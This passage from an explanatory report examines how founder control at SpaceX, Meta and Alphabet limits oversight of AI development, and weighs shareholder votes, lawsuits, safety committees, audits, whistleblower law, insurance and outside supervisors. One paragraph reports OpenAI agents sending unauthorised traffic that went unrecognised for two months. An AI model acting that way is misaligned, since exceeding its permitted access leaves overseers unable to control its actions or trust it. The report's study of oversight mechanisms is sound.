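Musk can also remove any other director, with or without a reason, by signing a written consent instead of calling a meeting. Legally, the directors could still refuse a contract or order the company to hold back an AI model, but he could replace them before the order took effect.

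In July 2025 Musk conceded to Tesla's investors that he shouldn't have so many votes that the board couldn't fire him if he went "crazy" (Fortune, 2025). His arrangement at SpaceX gives him that many. Davis (2026), in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?*, calls it the most extreme example of a wider trend among technology companies that go public.

Some of SpaceX's directors also have interests of their own. Antonio Gracias runs Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under three contracts worth $20.2 billion in total. He therefore profits from some of the AI spending he is supposed to oversee. An independent audit committee must review such deals in future, and directors may not take part in its decisions on deals in which they have an interest. But SpaceX uses the exemptions for controlled companies, so it doesn't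 need a majority of independent directors. Musk is also allowed to start or own businesses that compete with SpaceX.

### What can an unhappy shareholder do?

The June version of SpaceX's prospectus sends shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court. Arbitration, a private process that replaces a court, applies only if another court makes a final decision not to transfer a case there. Tully (2026), in *‘It’s crazy’*, reported instead that shareholders would have to take every claim to arbitration. The prospectus terms also cover claims under federal securities law, although a federal statute gives federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over some of them. SpaceX believes that shareholders can waive that protection but admits that its position is untested.

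In either forum, shareholders give up the right to a jury and cannot bring a class action, in which one lawsuit covers everyone with the same complaint. Suppose a company exaggerated its safety testing and a million small investors each lost $1,000 when the truth came out, for a total of $1 billion. Few of them would hire a lawyer to recover $1,000, so without a class action the company would probably pay for only a small part of the loss.

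Shareholders can sometimes sue directors on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. Delaware sets no minimum shareholding for an ordinary derivative suit. SpaceX, which moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, requires shareholders to hold 3% of its shares to bring one, a stake worth about $53 billion at the IPO price. The funds that Levine and colleagues represent have just over $1 trillion in total, and would together have to put about 5% of it into SpaceX to qualify. Valor's funds hold about 3.8%, which is enough to sue, though Tully writes that probably only Musk owns enough. Gracias, who runs Valor's funds, would be among the possible defendants.

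A shareholder who qualifies to sue must also overcome a legal presumption that directors acted in good faith and with proper information. Under Texas law, the shareholder has to prove that a breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Directors who approved a dangerous AI model after a careless review would probably not be liable to shareholders.

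The prospectus is unclear about how much stock a shareholder needs to make a proposal. One passage requires $1 million or 3% of the voting shares, while another requires 3%, which is worth about 53,000 times the $1 million. Either way, shareholders must hold the stock for six months and ask the holders of at least 67% of the votes for support. Shareholders other than Musk have less than 18% of the votes combined, so none of them can meet that condition without asking him.

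### The investors' letters and SpaceX's defence

The Council of Institutional Investors represents pension funds and other large owners with about $5.2 trillion. In its letter *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), the Council asked SpaceX to give every share one vote or, failing that, to end the extra votes within seven years. It also asked for independent directors, ordinary access to the courts and independent review of deals with Musk's other companies. The Council incorrectly wrote that Musk's voting power would rise from 85.1% to 88.4% after the IPO. The higher figure is for all Class B holders together, and Musk's own share fell.

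Another objection was about when SpaceX insiders could sell their shares. American law lets investors recover losses from false statements in an IPO filing, but only if they can trace their shares to that filing. Buyers can usually do this for the first 180 days, while insiders are barred from selling. SpaceX let many insiders sell part of their holdings soon after its second-quarter results, though Musk had to wait 366 days. The Council of Institutional Investors warned that insiders' shares would then mix with those sold in the IPO, and buyers would sooner lose the ability to recover losses.

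SpaceX argues that its takeover defences encourage bidders to negotiate with the board, and that its court rules help courts apply Texas law more consistently. The company calls Musk a driving force behind its success and believes that his large stake gives him a reason to help it prosper. In its prospectus, SpaceX also reserves the right to choose long-term projects over quicker profits.

SpaceX's history supports the last argument. Its first three rocket launches failed, and investors with the votes to stop the programme might have done so. But that argument is about who should make business decisions, and it isn't a reason to take away the right of shareholders who suspect fraud to join a class action.

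The council sent its letter two days before SpaceX priced its shares, probably too late to change the terms. The pension officials had made similar requests a month earlier, but SpaceX kept the provisions they opposed.

### How xAI lost its public purpose

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission.

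In March 2025, xAI took over X, the social network that Musk also controlled. SpaceX later bought xAI, but no new public purpose replaced xAI's earlier one, because SpaceX is an ordinary for-profit company. Musk was on both sides of both mergers. Levine and colleagues complain that SpaceX bought xAI without the independent committee that normally examines a deal with a controlling shareholder.

It is hard to show that losing its benefit corporation status changed xAI's conduct. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that rivals usually published, but a benefit corporation would not have had to publish one either. The loss of status does suggest that a public purpose offers little protection if the founder who adopted it can also drop it.

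### Zuckerberg, Page and Brin

Meta and Alphabet also give ten votes to each Class B share, but their founders have less power than Musk.

| | SpaceX | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the votes? | Elon Musk | Mark Zuckerberg | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together |
| Share of votes | 82% | About 61% | Slightly more than half |
| Share of the company | About 46% | About 13% | Slightly more than a tenth |
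| Can the board dismiss the chief executive? | No | Yes, but Zuckerberg can replace the directors | Yes, but the two founders can replace the directors |
| Do the extra votes expire on a set date? | No | No | No |

Zuckerberg can outvote the other shareholders. In 2019 a proposal for an independent chairman failed, although press estimates put its support at about 68% of the votes from outside investors.

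Zuckerberg has found it harder to ignore the share price. Meta's shares lost about 64% of their value in 2022, partly because he was spending heavily on virtual reality. That October, Altimeter Capital, a shareholder, publicly asked him to cut staff by 20% and limit that spending to $5 billion a year. Two weeks later Meta laid off 11,000 people, and Zuckerberg called 2023 a "year of efficiency". But the virtual reality division lost about $16 billion in 2023, more than it had in 2022. Zuckerberg's votes let him protect the project he cared about most, even though the fall in the share price pushed him to save money elsewhere.

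Meta's AI spending has followed a similar course. Its shares fell about 11% in one day in October 2025, after the company said its expenses would grow faster. Three months later it forecast capital spending of $115–135 billion for 2026, up from about $72 billion in 2025. Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, was also spending more on data centres, so Zuckerberg's votes don't explain the whole increase.

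A lawsuit has also restrained Zuckerberg. In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, planned to issue non-voting shares so that he could give away most of his wealth and keep control of the company. Investors brought a class action in Delaware, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial. SpaceX shareholders could not bring the same case as a class action.

At Alphabet, Page and Brin each have about a quarter of the votes. If they disagreed, the other shareholders could decide the vote. Neither founder runs the company, so its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has to keep the support of at least one of them or of the other shareholders.

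### DeepMind's failed attempt to become independent

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's founders got Google to promise an ethics board to oversee DeepMind's technology. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes the board's first meeting, held at SpaceX in 2015. Musk attended and thought it was worthless. Google never published a list of the board's members.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking Google for more independence. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had wanted an independent legal structure, such as the kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. In 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups, and gave the combined lab the job of building its main models.

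A parent company without a controlling founder might also have refused to give DeepMind independence, since DeepMind had cost it a great deal of money and was becoming essential to its products. But Page and Brin could have used their votes to uphold an independence agreement if other shareholders objected. DeepMind's founders had given up any vote when they sold their shares, so they had to persuade Google. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to use AI for weapons, although DeepMind's founders had opposed military use when they sold the company.

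### Why do investors accept these terms?

At Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's board vote counts for one more than the votes of all the other directors combined, according to The Information. On a board of five, she would have five votes to the others' four, so she could pass or block any proposal. Investors still provided $2 billion in July 2025, before the company had a product.

Investors accepted weaker voting rights because few people had led the development of a successful frontier model, and many funds wanted to back someone who had. A fund that insisted on normal voting rights would probably have lost its place to another fund.

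Public investors face the same problem. Joseph Lucoski, a securities lawyer, told Tully that exchanges would normally push back against terms as one-sided as SpaceX's, but that everyone wanted part of the largest IPO ever. If one pension fund refuses to buy, it gives up the possible profit and the terms stay the same.

Funds that track a stock index have even less choice, because they must buy whatever the index includes. Levine and colleagues expected to become SpaceX shareholders this way whether they liked its governance or not.

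Accepting founder control can also be a reasonable bet. If an investor sees a 20% chance that an unrestrained founder will halve the company's value, the expected loss is 10%. Buying still makes sense if the founder's freedom makes the company worth 15% more on average. Google's founders warned investors in 2004 that they would have little influence over strategy, and those who bought anyway earned large returns.

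### What happened at other companies with unequal votes?

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick studied American dual-class companies, which have shares with different voting rights, from 1994 to 2002. These made up about 6% of listed companies at the time. Companies were worth more when insiders were entitled to a larger share of the profits and less when insiders had more of the votes. When they used a method designed to separate cause from coincidence, the estimates were similar but less certain.

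A finding in their 2004 working paper matters more for an AI race. Companies whose insiders had more votes tended to invest less and grow more slowly, while those whose insiders owned more of the profits tended to invest more and grow faster. Gompers and colleagues concluded that managers who are secure in their jobs may become complacent. On that evidence, Musk's 46% stake would encourage expansion more than his 82% of the votes. But the evidence may not apply to him, because a typical controlling shareholder in the 1990s ran an established business, often a family one, and was not racing to build superintelligence.

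*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones between 1980 and 2015. Dual-class companies tended to be worth more when they listed, but this premium turned into a discount roughly six to nine years later. In 2018, Robert Jackson, then a member of the US securities regulator, examined 157 dual-class IPOs. Seven or more years after listing, companies whose unequal votes never expired traded at a significant discount to those with an expiry date.

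Neither comparison proves that unequal votes cause the decline, because founders choose these structures for particular kinds of company. Some large companies with unequal votes, including Meta and Alphabet, did well between 2007 and 2017. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, calculated in 2018 that leaving out companies with unequal votes would have lowered the annual return of its world index by about 0.3 percentage points over that period.

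*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) offers the best-known defence of founder control. A founder may see value that investors cannot check until the project is finished, so investors with the power to interfere might stop it too early. Henry Ford, for example, fell out with early backers before he was free to build a cheap car for ordinary people. Goshen and Hamdani think courts should let such founders run the business freely but protect other shareholders from self-dealing, such as a founder selling the company an asset at an inflated price. SpaceX gives Musk this freedom, but its limits on lawsuits weaken shareholders' protection against self-dealing.

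Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* that a founder's advantage doesn't last. The skills that built a company may become outdated, and the founder may grow old or ill. One of their examples is Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS in his nineties while people close to him fought in court over his mental capacity.

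A founder whose leadership is getting worse may also have little financial reason to give up control. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a $1 trillion company, and giving every share an equal vote would raise the company's value by 5%. Shareholders would gain $50 billion in total, but only $5 billion of that would go to the founder. A founder who values being in charge at more than $5 billion would refuse. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore propose that unequal voting rights expire after a fixed period unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them.

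A seven-year limit would have ended Google's unequal votes in 2011 and Facebook's in 2019, before either company entered the current AI race. It would leave Musk in control of SpaceX until 2033. That may be soon enough to protect shareholders from an ageing founder, but it would not protect against a dangerous decision in the next few years.

### Freedom to wait and freedom to rush

Voting control lets a founder delay a model while investors complain, and it lets the same founder release one while directors object. Whether this makes a company safer depends on the founder and on how well ordinary governance works. Let *q* be the chance that a founder is careful, *a* the chance that investors would force a careful founder to hurry, and *b* the chance that directors or shareholders would stop a reckless one. Founder control is then safer if

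*q* × *a* > (1 − *q*) × *b*.

If *a* is 30% and *b* is 20%, founder control is safer when *q* is above 40%.

Shareholders probably wouldn't stop a reckless founder, because a risky release can raise the share price until something goes wrong. Independent directors are more likely to act, since they can see internal test results and have a legal duty to consider them. SpaceX's ban on dismissing Musk may therefore matter more for safety than his 82% of the votes. Zuckerberg's directors can at least dismiss him and make their reasons public before he replaces them.

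The value of *q* can also change over time. A founder may become more reckless with age or after a rival's success, and control may pass to someone investors never chose. The Nightly reports that Musk's Class B shares can pass to his heirs through trusts and still carry ten votes each.

Competition is another reason for concern, because one reckless founder whom nobody can remove could make the careful founders' companies less safe too. A careful founder can use control to delay their own company's AI model, and Zuckerberg says Meta has done so. But in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the front-runner has to lower its own safety when a close follower is willing to take more risk. If each of three controlling founders independently has a 20% chance of being reckless, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them is.

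## What can shareholders, courts, insurers and regulators do to restrain a company?

A founder who controls the votes can replace directors who try to stop a release, so a lasting restraint has to come partly from people the founder doesn't appoint. Shareholders, judges, insurers and regulators all have some power over an AI company. How much depends on who can use it, what it can force the company to do, how quickly it takes effect, and whether a controlling founder can ignore it. Speed matters because frontier labs release new models every few months, while a lawsuit can take years.

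### Shareholder votes on AI

Under Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a shareholder who has owned at least $2,000 of a company's stock for three years can put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. Delaware law reserves decisions such as spending for the directors, so many binding proposals would be improper, according to *The SEC, Delaware and the High Stakes for Investors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). Most proposals therefore only request something, usually a report, and the directors may refuse even if most shareholders vote in favor.

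Shareholder support for AI proposals is low and falling. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, these proposals received an average of 21.4% of the vote in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote.

These averages understate support among outside investors because they include the founders' ten-vote shares. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 504 million votes for a report on how the company oversees the data it uses for AI and 4,447 million against, or 10.2% in favour. The blog post *Meta AGM Results* subtracts Mark Zuckerberg's 3,419 million votes from those against, which raises support to 32.9% (504 million of 1,532 million votes). *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data from corporate filings, makes a similar estimate by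 excluding all of Alphabet's ten-vote shares. The Microsoft results below come from Microsoft (2025).

| Meeting | What the proposal asked for | Support as counted | Estimated support without insiders' ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| | Formal AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
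| | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| | Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Amazon, May 2026 | Report on data centres and climate commitments | 18.4% | No such shares |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data | 13.4% | No such shares |
| | Report on AI tools for oil and gas | 8.8% | No such shares |
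| | Report on censorship in generative AI | 0.7% | No such shares |

The Alphabet estimates are upper limits, because they assume that every ten-vote share opposed the proposals. If only Larry Page's and Sergey Brin's votes are left out, support for the data report was about 31%. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has ordinary shares. If he cast a tenth of the votes and opposed the climate report, about 20% of the other votes supported it.

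Even without the founders' votes, none of these AI proposals would have passed, so founder control did not decide them. Founder control did defeat proposals to give every share one vote, which received 31.1% at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta but would have received an estimated 95.9% and 85.2% without the insiders' votes. Outside investors were much more willing to vote for more power over these companies than for the AI proposals. The proposal for a data report was also about two and a half times as popular with outside investors at Alphabet and Meta as at Microsoft. One possible reason is that investors can vote yes in protest without the proposal passing when the founder is certain to defeat it.

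No proposal in the table asked a company to delay a model or spend less. The closest thing to a result was at Alphabet, where the board opposed the audit committee proposal partly because it had set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. That committee met once that year. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an appeal for votes hosted by an investor network, had argued that a named committee would give AI the expertise and attention it needs. Alphabet may have created its committee in response to such demands, or it may have wanted one anyway.

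Voting against directors is a stronger threat, unless the founder controls the vote. At Meta, 82.7% of votes supported the director John Elkann, who had attended fewer than three-quarters of the previous year's meetings. Without Zuckerberg's votes, Elkann would have received 44.6%.

Shareholders also have to wait for the annual meeting to put an objection to a vote. Microsoft held its last meeting in December 2025, and its next is on 8 December 2026, according to Microsoft's *Annual Meeting*. A shareholder who objected to a model released in between could wait months.

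Even shareholders' modest right to put a proposal to a vote is at risk. Companies used to ask SEC staff whether they could leave a proposal off the ballot. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve, the staff agreed to five, and four of the rest went to a vote. In November 2025 the staff stopped answering most of these requests. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals, and none reached the ballot. But companies overall excluded fewer proposals in 2026, and many more shareholders went to court to keep theirs on the ballot, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*.

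In August 2026 the SEC's staff stopped answering these requests altogether, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). Ballotpedia reported that the SEC planned to publish a proposal in October to rescind all of Rule 14a-8 and leave the matter to the states. Shareholders might then find it hard to make proposals. SpaceX's terms, for example, require a shareholder with a proposal to ask holders of at least 67% of the votes for support.

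### Do investors who own everything have a reason to object?

A large pension or index fund is a "universal owner", meaning that it owns a small part of nearly every listed company. In theory, it should dislike risks that an AI company's other shareholders would accept, because it also owns the companies that an accident would hurt.

Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company. Releasing a model early would add $40 billion to an AI company's value, but it would also carry a 2% chance of an accident that costs other listed companies $5 trillion. The fund would gain $400 million on its AI shares and lose an expected $1 billion on the rest, so it should oppose the release, while an investor who owns only the AI company should support it.

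*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to argue that funds should question every AI lab they own, publish which ones answer, and vote accordingly. It adds that the same funds own the banks, hospitals and manufacturers that now rely on AI, where a faulty system could repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. A fund cannot avoid the resulting losses by spreading its money more widely.

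But a universal owner also profits when AI makes other companies more productive. If the early release in the example brought those companies $100 billion of extra value, the fund would gain another $1 billion and should support the release after all. Nobody can estimate either figure well. The calculation also omits harm to people who own no shares, and if a catastrophe killed everyone, no shareholder would be left to bear the financial loss.

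Fund managers have a weaker incentive than the people whose money they manage. A manager that charges 0.05% a year and saves its clients $1 billion earns an extra $500,000 a year, from which it must pay for the research. Rival funds that did nothing get the same benefit. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, is about as close to a universal owner as any investor. It did not support the climate proposal at Amazon, saying that it rejects such proposals when it sees no significant gaps in a company's management or reporting. Amazon (2026) had told shareholders that it already published regular updates.

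NBIM also voted to re-elect Patricia Stonesifer, a long-serving Amazon director. PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* records a campaign by other investors who held her committee mainly responsible for keeping shareholder proposals off the ballot.

A universal owner cannot easily turn to the courts either. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the directors should consider how the company's conduct affected shareholders' other investments. A Delaware judge dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders only as investors in that company. Under this ruling, Meta's directors do not breach their duties to a fund just because Meta profits at the expense of the fund's other holdings.

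### Suing directors who ignored a danger

Directors must try in good faith to find out whether their company is breaking the law or endangering people. The duty takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its reports.

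The judge in *Caremark* called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on. The shareholder has to show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. Directors would probably not be liable if they believed a misleading summary of a model's test results.

The claim also belongs to the company, so the directors normally decide whether to pursue it. To pursue it without their approval, a shareholder must give specific reasons why at least half the board could not judge the matter fairly, and must do so before the court orders the other side to hand over evidence. Most shareholders therefore begin by asking for the company's records. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the right to see them, mainly to formal documents such as board minutes.

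Courts also treat breaking the law differently from taking a bad business risk. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed *Caremark* claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages, because misjudging a market is not illegal. A reckless but lawful AI release would be a similar case. Safety laws could therefore strengthen these suits. If a law requires a company to follow its published safety plan, directors who knowingly let managers ignore the plan have allowed the company to break the law.

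The claims that succeed usually involve deaths and an obvious gap in supervision. Three people died in 2015 after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell, whose board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. The resulting lawsuit settled for $60 million after Delaware's Supreme Court let it proceed in 2019. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people and a judge found that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety.

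An AI company can avoid Blue Bell's mistake by creating a committee that meets regularly and keeps minutes. The threat of a lawsuit gives directors a strong reason to set up a reporting system but a weaker one to act on what they learn, since a shareholder would have to prove that they consciously ignored it.

Zuckerberg's votes could not protect him from a suit of this kind over users' privacy. He and other current and former Meta directors settled it for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of trial. But the scandal behind the case had become public in 2018, the sum was about one eight-thousandth of Meta's 2026 market value, and Zuckerberg kept his job and his votes. At SpaceX, Texas law and the company's 3% ownership requirement make even a settlement like this unlikely.

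### Safety committees and internal auditors

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that the law should require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. They examine OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and ask whether companies that build a public purpose into unusual structures neglect ordinary good governance. They argue that these structures create their own conflicts of interest. A legal requirement would apply to every AI start-up regardless of the structure its founders chose, and a founder could not quietly drop it the way xAI dropped its benefit corporation status.

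A rule requiring oversight committees only at start-ups would not cover Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. It would also add little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have such committees, unless it specified the committees' powers. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, while the proposal for Alphabet's audit committee covered only oversight.

American law on audit committees offers a template for safety committees at AI companies. Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, it has required a listed company's audit committee to consist of independent directors, hire the outside auditor, receive employees' complaints about accounting and have money for its own advisers. These rules apply even to companies with a controlling shareholder. A safety committee with the same rights could hire its own experts to test an AI model. But Elon Musk could still remove any SpaceX director who served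 on it, unless the law also protected members from dismissal.

A committee also needs honest information from someone inside the company. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposes a team that checks whether the company's risk controls work and reports directly to the board instead of to the managers it examines. The team could also receive whistleblower complaints. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal auditors, but Nasdaq does not.

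Internal auditors might have noticed earlier that OpenAI's agents were misbehaving. According to a United Nations panel whose findings Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody at the company understood how serious it was until an audit in July. A team that regularly reviewed unexplained incidents would have had two months to connect them. Few auditors know how to judge a frontier model, though, and Schuett concedes that internal auditors can find only the problems they can recognise. Schuett also concedes that they slow work down and can come to serve senior managers' interests.

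### What the law can reach inside a company

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Under the act, frontier developers may not punish employees who assess or manage safety risks if those employees report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

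Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. They have to update the employee who made the report every month and tell directors about the reports at least once a quarter, except for any director accused in one. This gives a board information that a chief executive cannot easily filter. But a company could finish testing a model and release it between two quarterly reports. The protection also excludes contractors, as well as employees whose jobs have nothing to do with safety, and nobody is required to stop work because of a warning.

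Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, by which time frontier labs will have released several more generations of models. An auditor can look for problems that no employee has dared to report, and a founder cannot cancel a legal requirement by outvoting other shareholders. The audits' effect will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors and what happens when they find a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars and collapsed after Andersen had approved its accounts.

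The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

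The accord may still have some legal effect. A listed company that tells investors it has an independent auditor when it doesn't could face a claim for misleading them. But a company that openly abandoned the accord would break no law. California's attorney general has a firmer agreement with OpenAI, a 2025 contract that he can enforce, but it covers only that company.

### Making companies insure against catastrophe

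Insurance could make a company pay for risks before an accident happens. Suppose an AI company is worth $50 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. A precaution that costs $200 million a year and halves the danger would save the public $500 million but the company only $25 million, so the company has no financial reason to take it.

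If the law required the company to insure the full $1 trillion, and the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the premium would be $1 billion a year. The company would then spend $200 million on the precaution, because that would halve the premium, saving $500 million.

This works only if the insurer notices the precaution and lowers the premium. If it charges a flat fee, the company saves nothing by being careful, not even the original $25 million, because the insurer now bears the loss. Economists call this weakening of caution moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the moral hazard. An insurer can inspect the company, pay for safety research, make the company bear part of each loss, or refuse to cover unsafe practices.

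Insurers sometimes do the opposite. Trout cites cases in which they charged too little to win customers, settled for superficial checks or encouraged clients to hide information that could be used against them in court. Accurate pricing is even harder for a new technology such as AI, because insurers have no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate premiums.

Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement that covers catastrophes but not routine risks. Customers already punish a company whose product often fails, but they have less reason to care about accidents that mainly hurt other people. Trout would prefer a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the AI companies it insures. Each company would then help pay for the others' accidents and have reason to demand that they be careful. The law would also forbid a company to rely on an insurer that it alone owns, since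 the company would still bear the risk itself. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he writes that it did not fund the research.

The amount of cover needed is a serious obstacle. In the example above, $100 billion of cover would not make the precaution worthwhile, because the company would save $50 million on its premium and $25 million on its own uninsured losses, far less than the $200 million cost. It would need at least $350 billion of cover, while all the world's natural disasters in 2024 cost insurers about $140 billion. Insurance also covers only what a court could make the company pay, so it has little effect where victims cannot prove who caused the harm, and it cannot compensate anyone for human extinction.

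Even a well-priced insurance premium is more likely to persuade a company to take cheap precautions than to delay a release for long. A quarter without growth would cost Anthropic roughly $80 billion of revenue by the end of 2030, on the assumptions used earlier for its computing contracts. A company facing that loss would pay another $500 million for insurance instead. An insurer could stop the release only by refusing cover altogether, and only if the law forbade releasing a model without insurance.

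### "Who can say no?"

Rosenbacke and colleagues published their paper in October 2026, after the leaders of several labs had said that AI was advancing too fast. They ask every company that builds or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
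- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A useful answer must name a person, a date and a number that someone else can measure. It must also describe a power to stop the system and say whether anyone has used or tested that power. Otherwise, a company could answer with a general statement about its commitment to safety.

The central proposal is that the company write a record of each important decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The company would later add the outcome. These records would cover releases as well as earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to call minor. The public would see a summary naming the decision-maker, while an outside supervisor would read everything, including the names of those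 who objected.

If a model then caused harm, reviewers would ask whether the person in charge had disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, not just whether the decision turned out badly. Such a record could also help shareholders show that directors knew of a danger and ignored it. Partly for that reason, companies' lawyers will probably resist keeping one and may advise executives to write as little as possible. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise the related danger that people who fear blame will choose whatever is easiest to defend.

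They also want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, though neither number would show that a model is safe. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months, and one team needs six months to review each. In two years the company would finish six models, and the team could review at most four. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unfinished checks "review debt". Each company would also state in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next step.

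A company could publish all this immediately and on its own, without slowing down. Next, labs would sign a contract giving an outside supervisor the power to stop large training runs, releases of very capable models, and agents that operate outside a closed test environment. The supervisor would have more power than the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, who can observe and report but cannot stop anything. The labs would pay into a common fund so that none of them employed its own supervisor. The supervisor could use its power only once enough labs had signed, so the first to sign would not fall behind. Legislation would follow, because a lab could withdraw from the contract when a stop became expensive.

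Rosenbacke and colleagues' best precedent is the New York clearing house, a private association of banks that inspected its members and suspended those that failed inspection, long before the United States had a central bank. They collected fifty such mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, and found that almost all began with one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. But they chose the examples themselves, and rules that one party adopted and everyone else ignored are less likely to be remembered. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

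Regulators also may not use the legal powers they have. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad authority over it, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. At a company with a controlling founder, the record of a decision might only show that the founder overruled every objection. The public would know whom to blame, but nobody inside the company could reverse the decision.

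### The checks compared

The table includes proposals that no legislature or company has yet adopted.

| Check | Who can trigger it? | What can it compel? | How fast is it? | Can a controlling founder ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder proposal | A shareholder with a small, long-held stake, under the current SEC rule | A vote, but usually no action | Once a year | Yes |
| Pressure from universal owners | Large funds | Nothing directly; they can vote against directors or sell | Days to sell, up to a year to vote | Mostly, though a lower share price makes raising money more expensive |
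| *Caremark* lawsuit | A shareholder, after harm to the company | Payment to the company, and sometimes reforms | Years | No, but the founder usually keeps control |
| Board safety committee (required by law only as a proposal) | Its members | Whatever the law or charter allows, possibly a halt | Days, if it has the information | Yes, if the founder can replace its members |
| Internal audit | The auditors or the board | Access to records and a report to directors | Weeks or months | Yes, if the board won't act |
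| California's whistleblower law | An employee who works on safety risks | Protection from punishment, and reports to directors | Immediately for a report to the state; up to a quarter for the board | The founder can ignore the warning but may not punish the employee |
| Illinois's independent audits | The law itself | An outside examination | From 2028 | Not lawfully |
| White House accord | The companies that signed it | Nothing enforceable | Whenever they choose | Yes |
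| Compulsory insurance (proposed) | Legislators, then the insurer | Higher premiums, inspections or loss of cover | Before release, if the law requires cover first | Not lawfully, but a rich company can pay the premium |
| Public decision records (proposed) | The company | An explanation with a name attached | Before each decision | Yes, unless a contract or law requires them |
| Outside supervisor with power to stop (proposed) | The supervisor | A halt to training, a release or the use of agents | Days | Under a contract, by withdrawing; under a law, not lawfully |

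## Did governance structure affect which companies slowed down?

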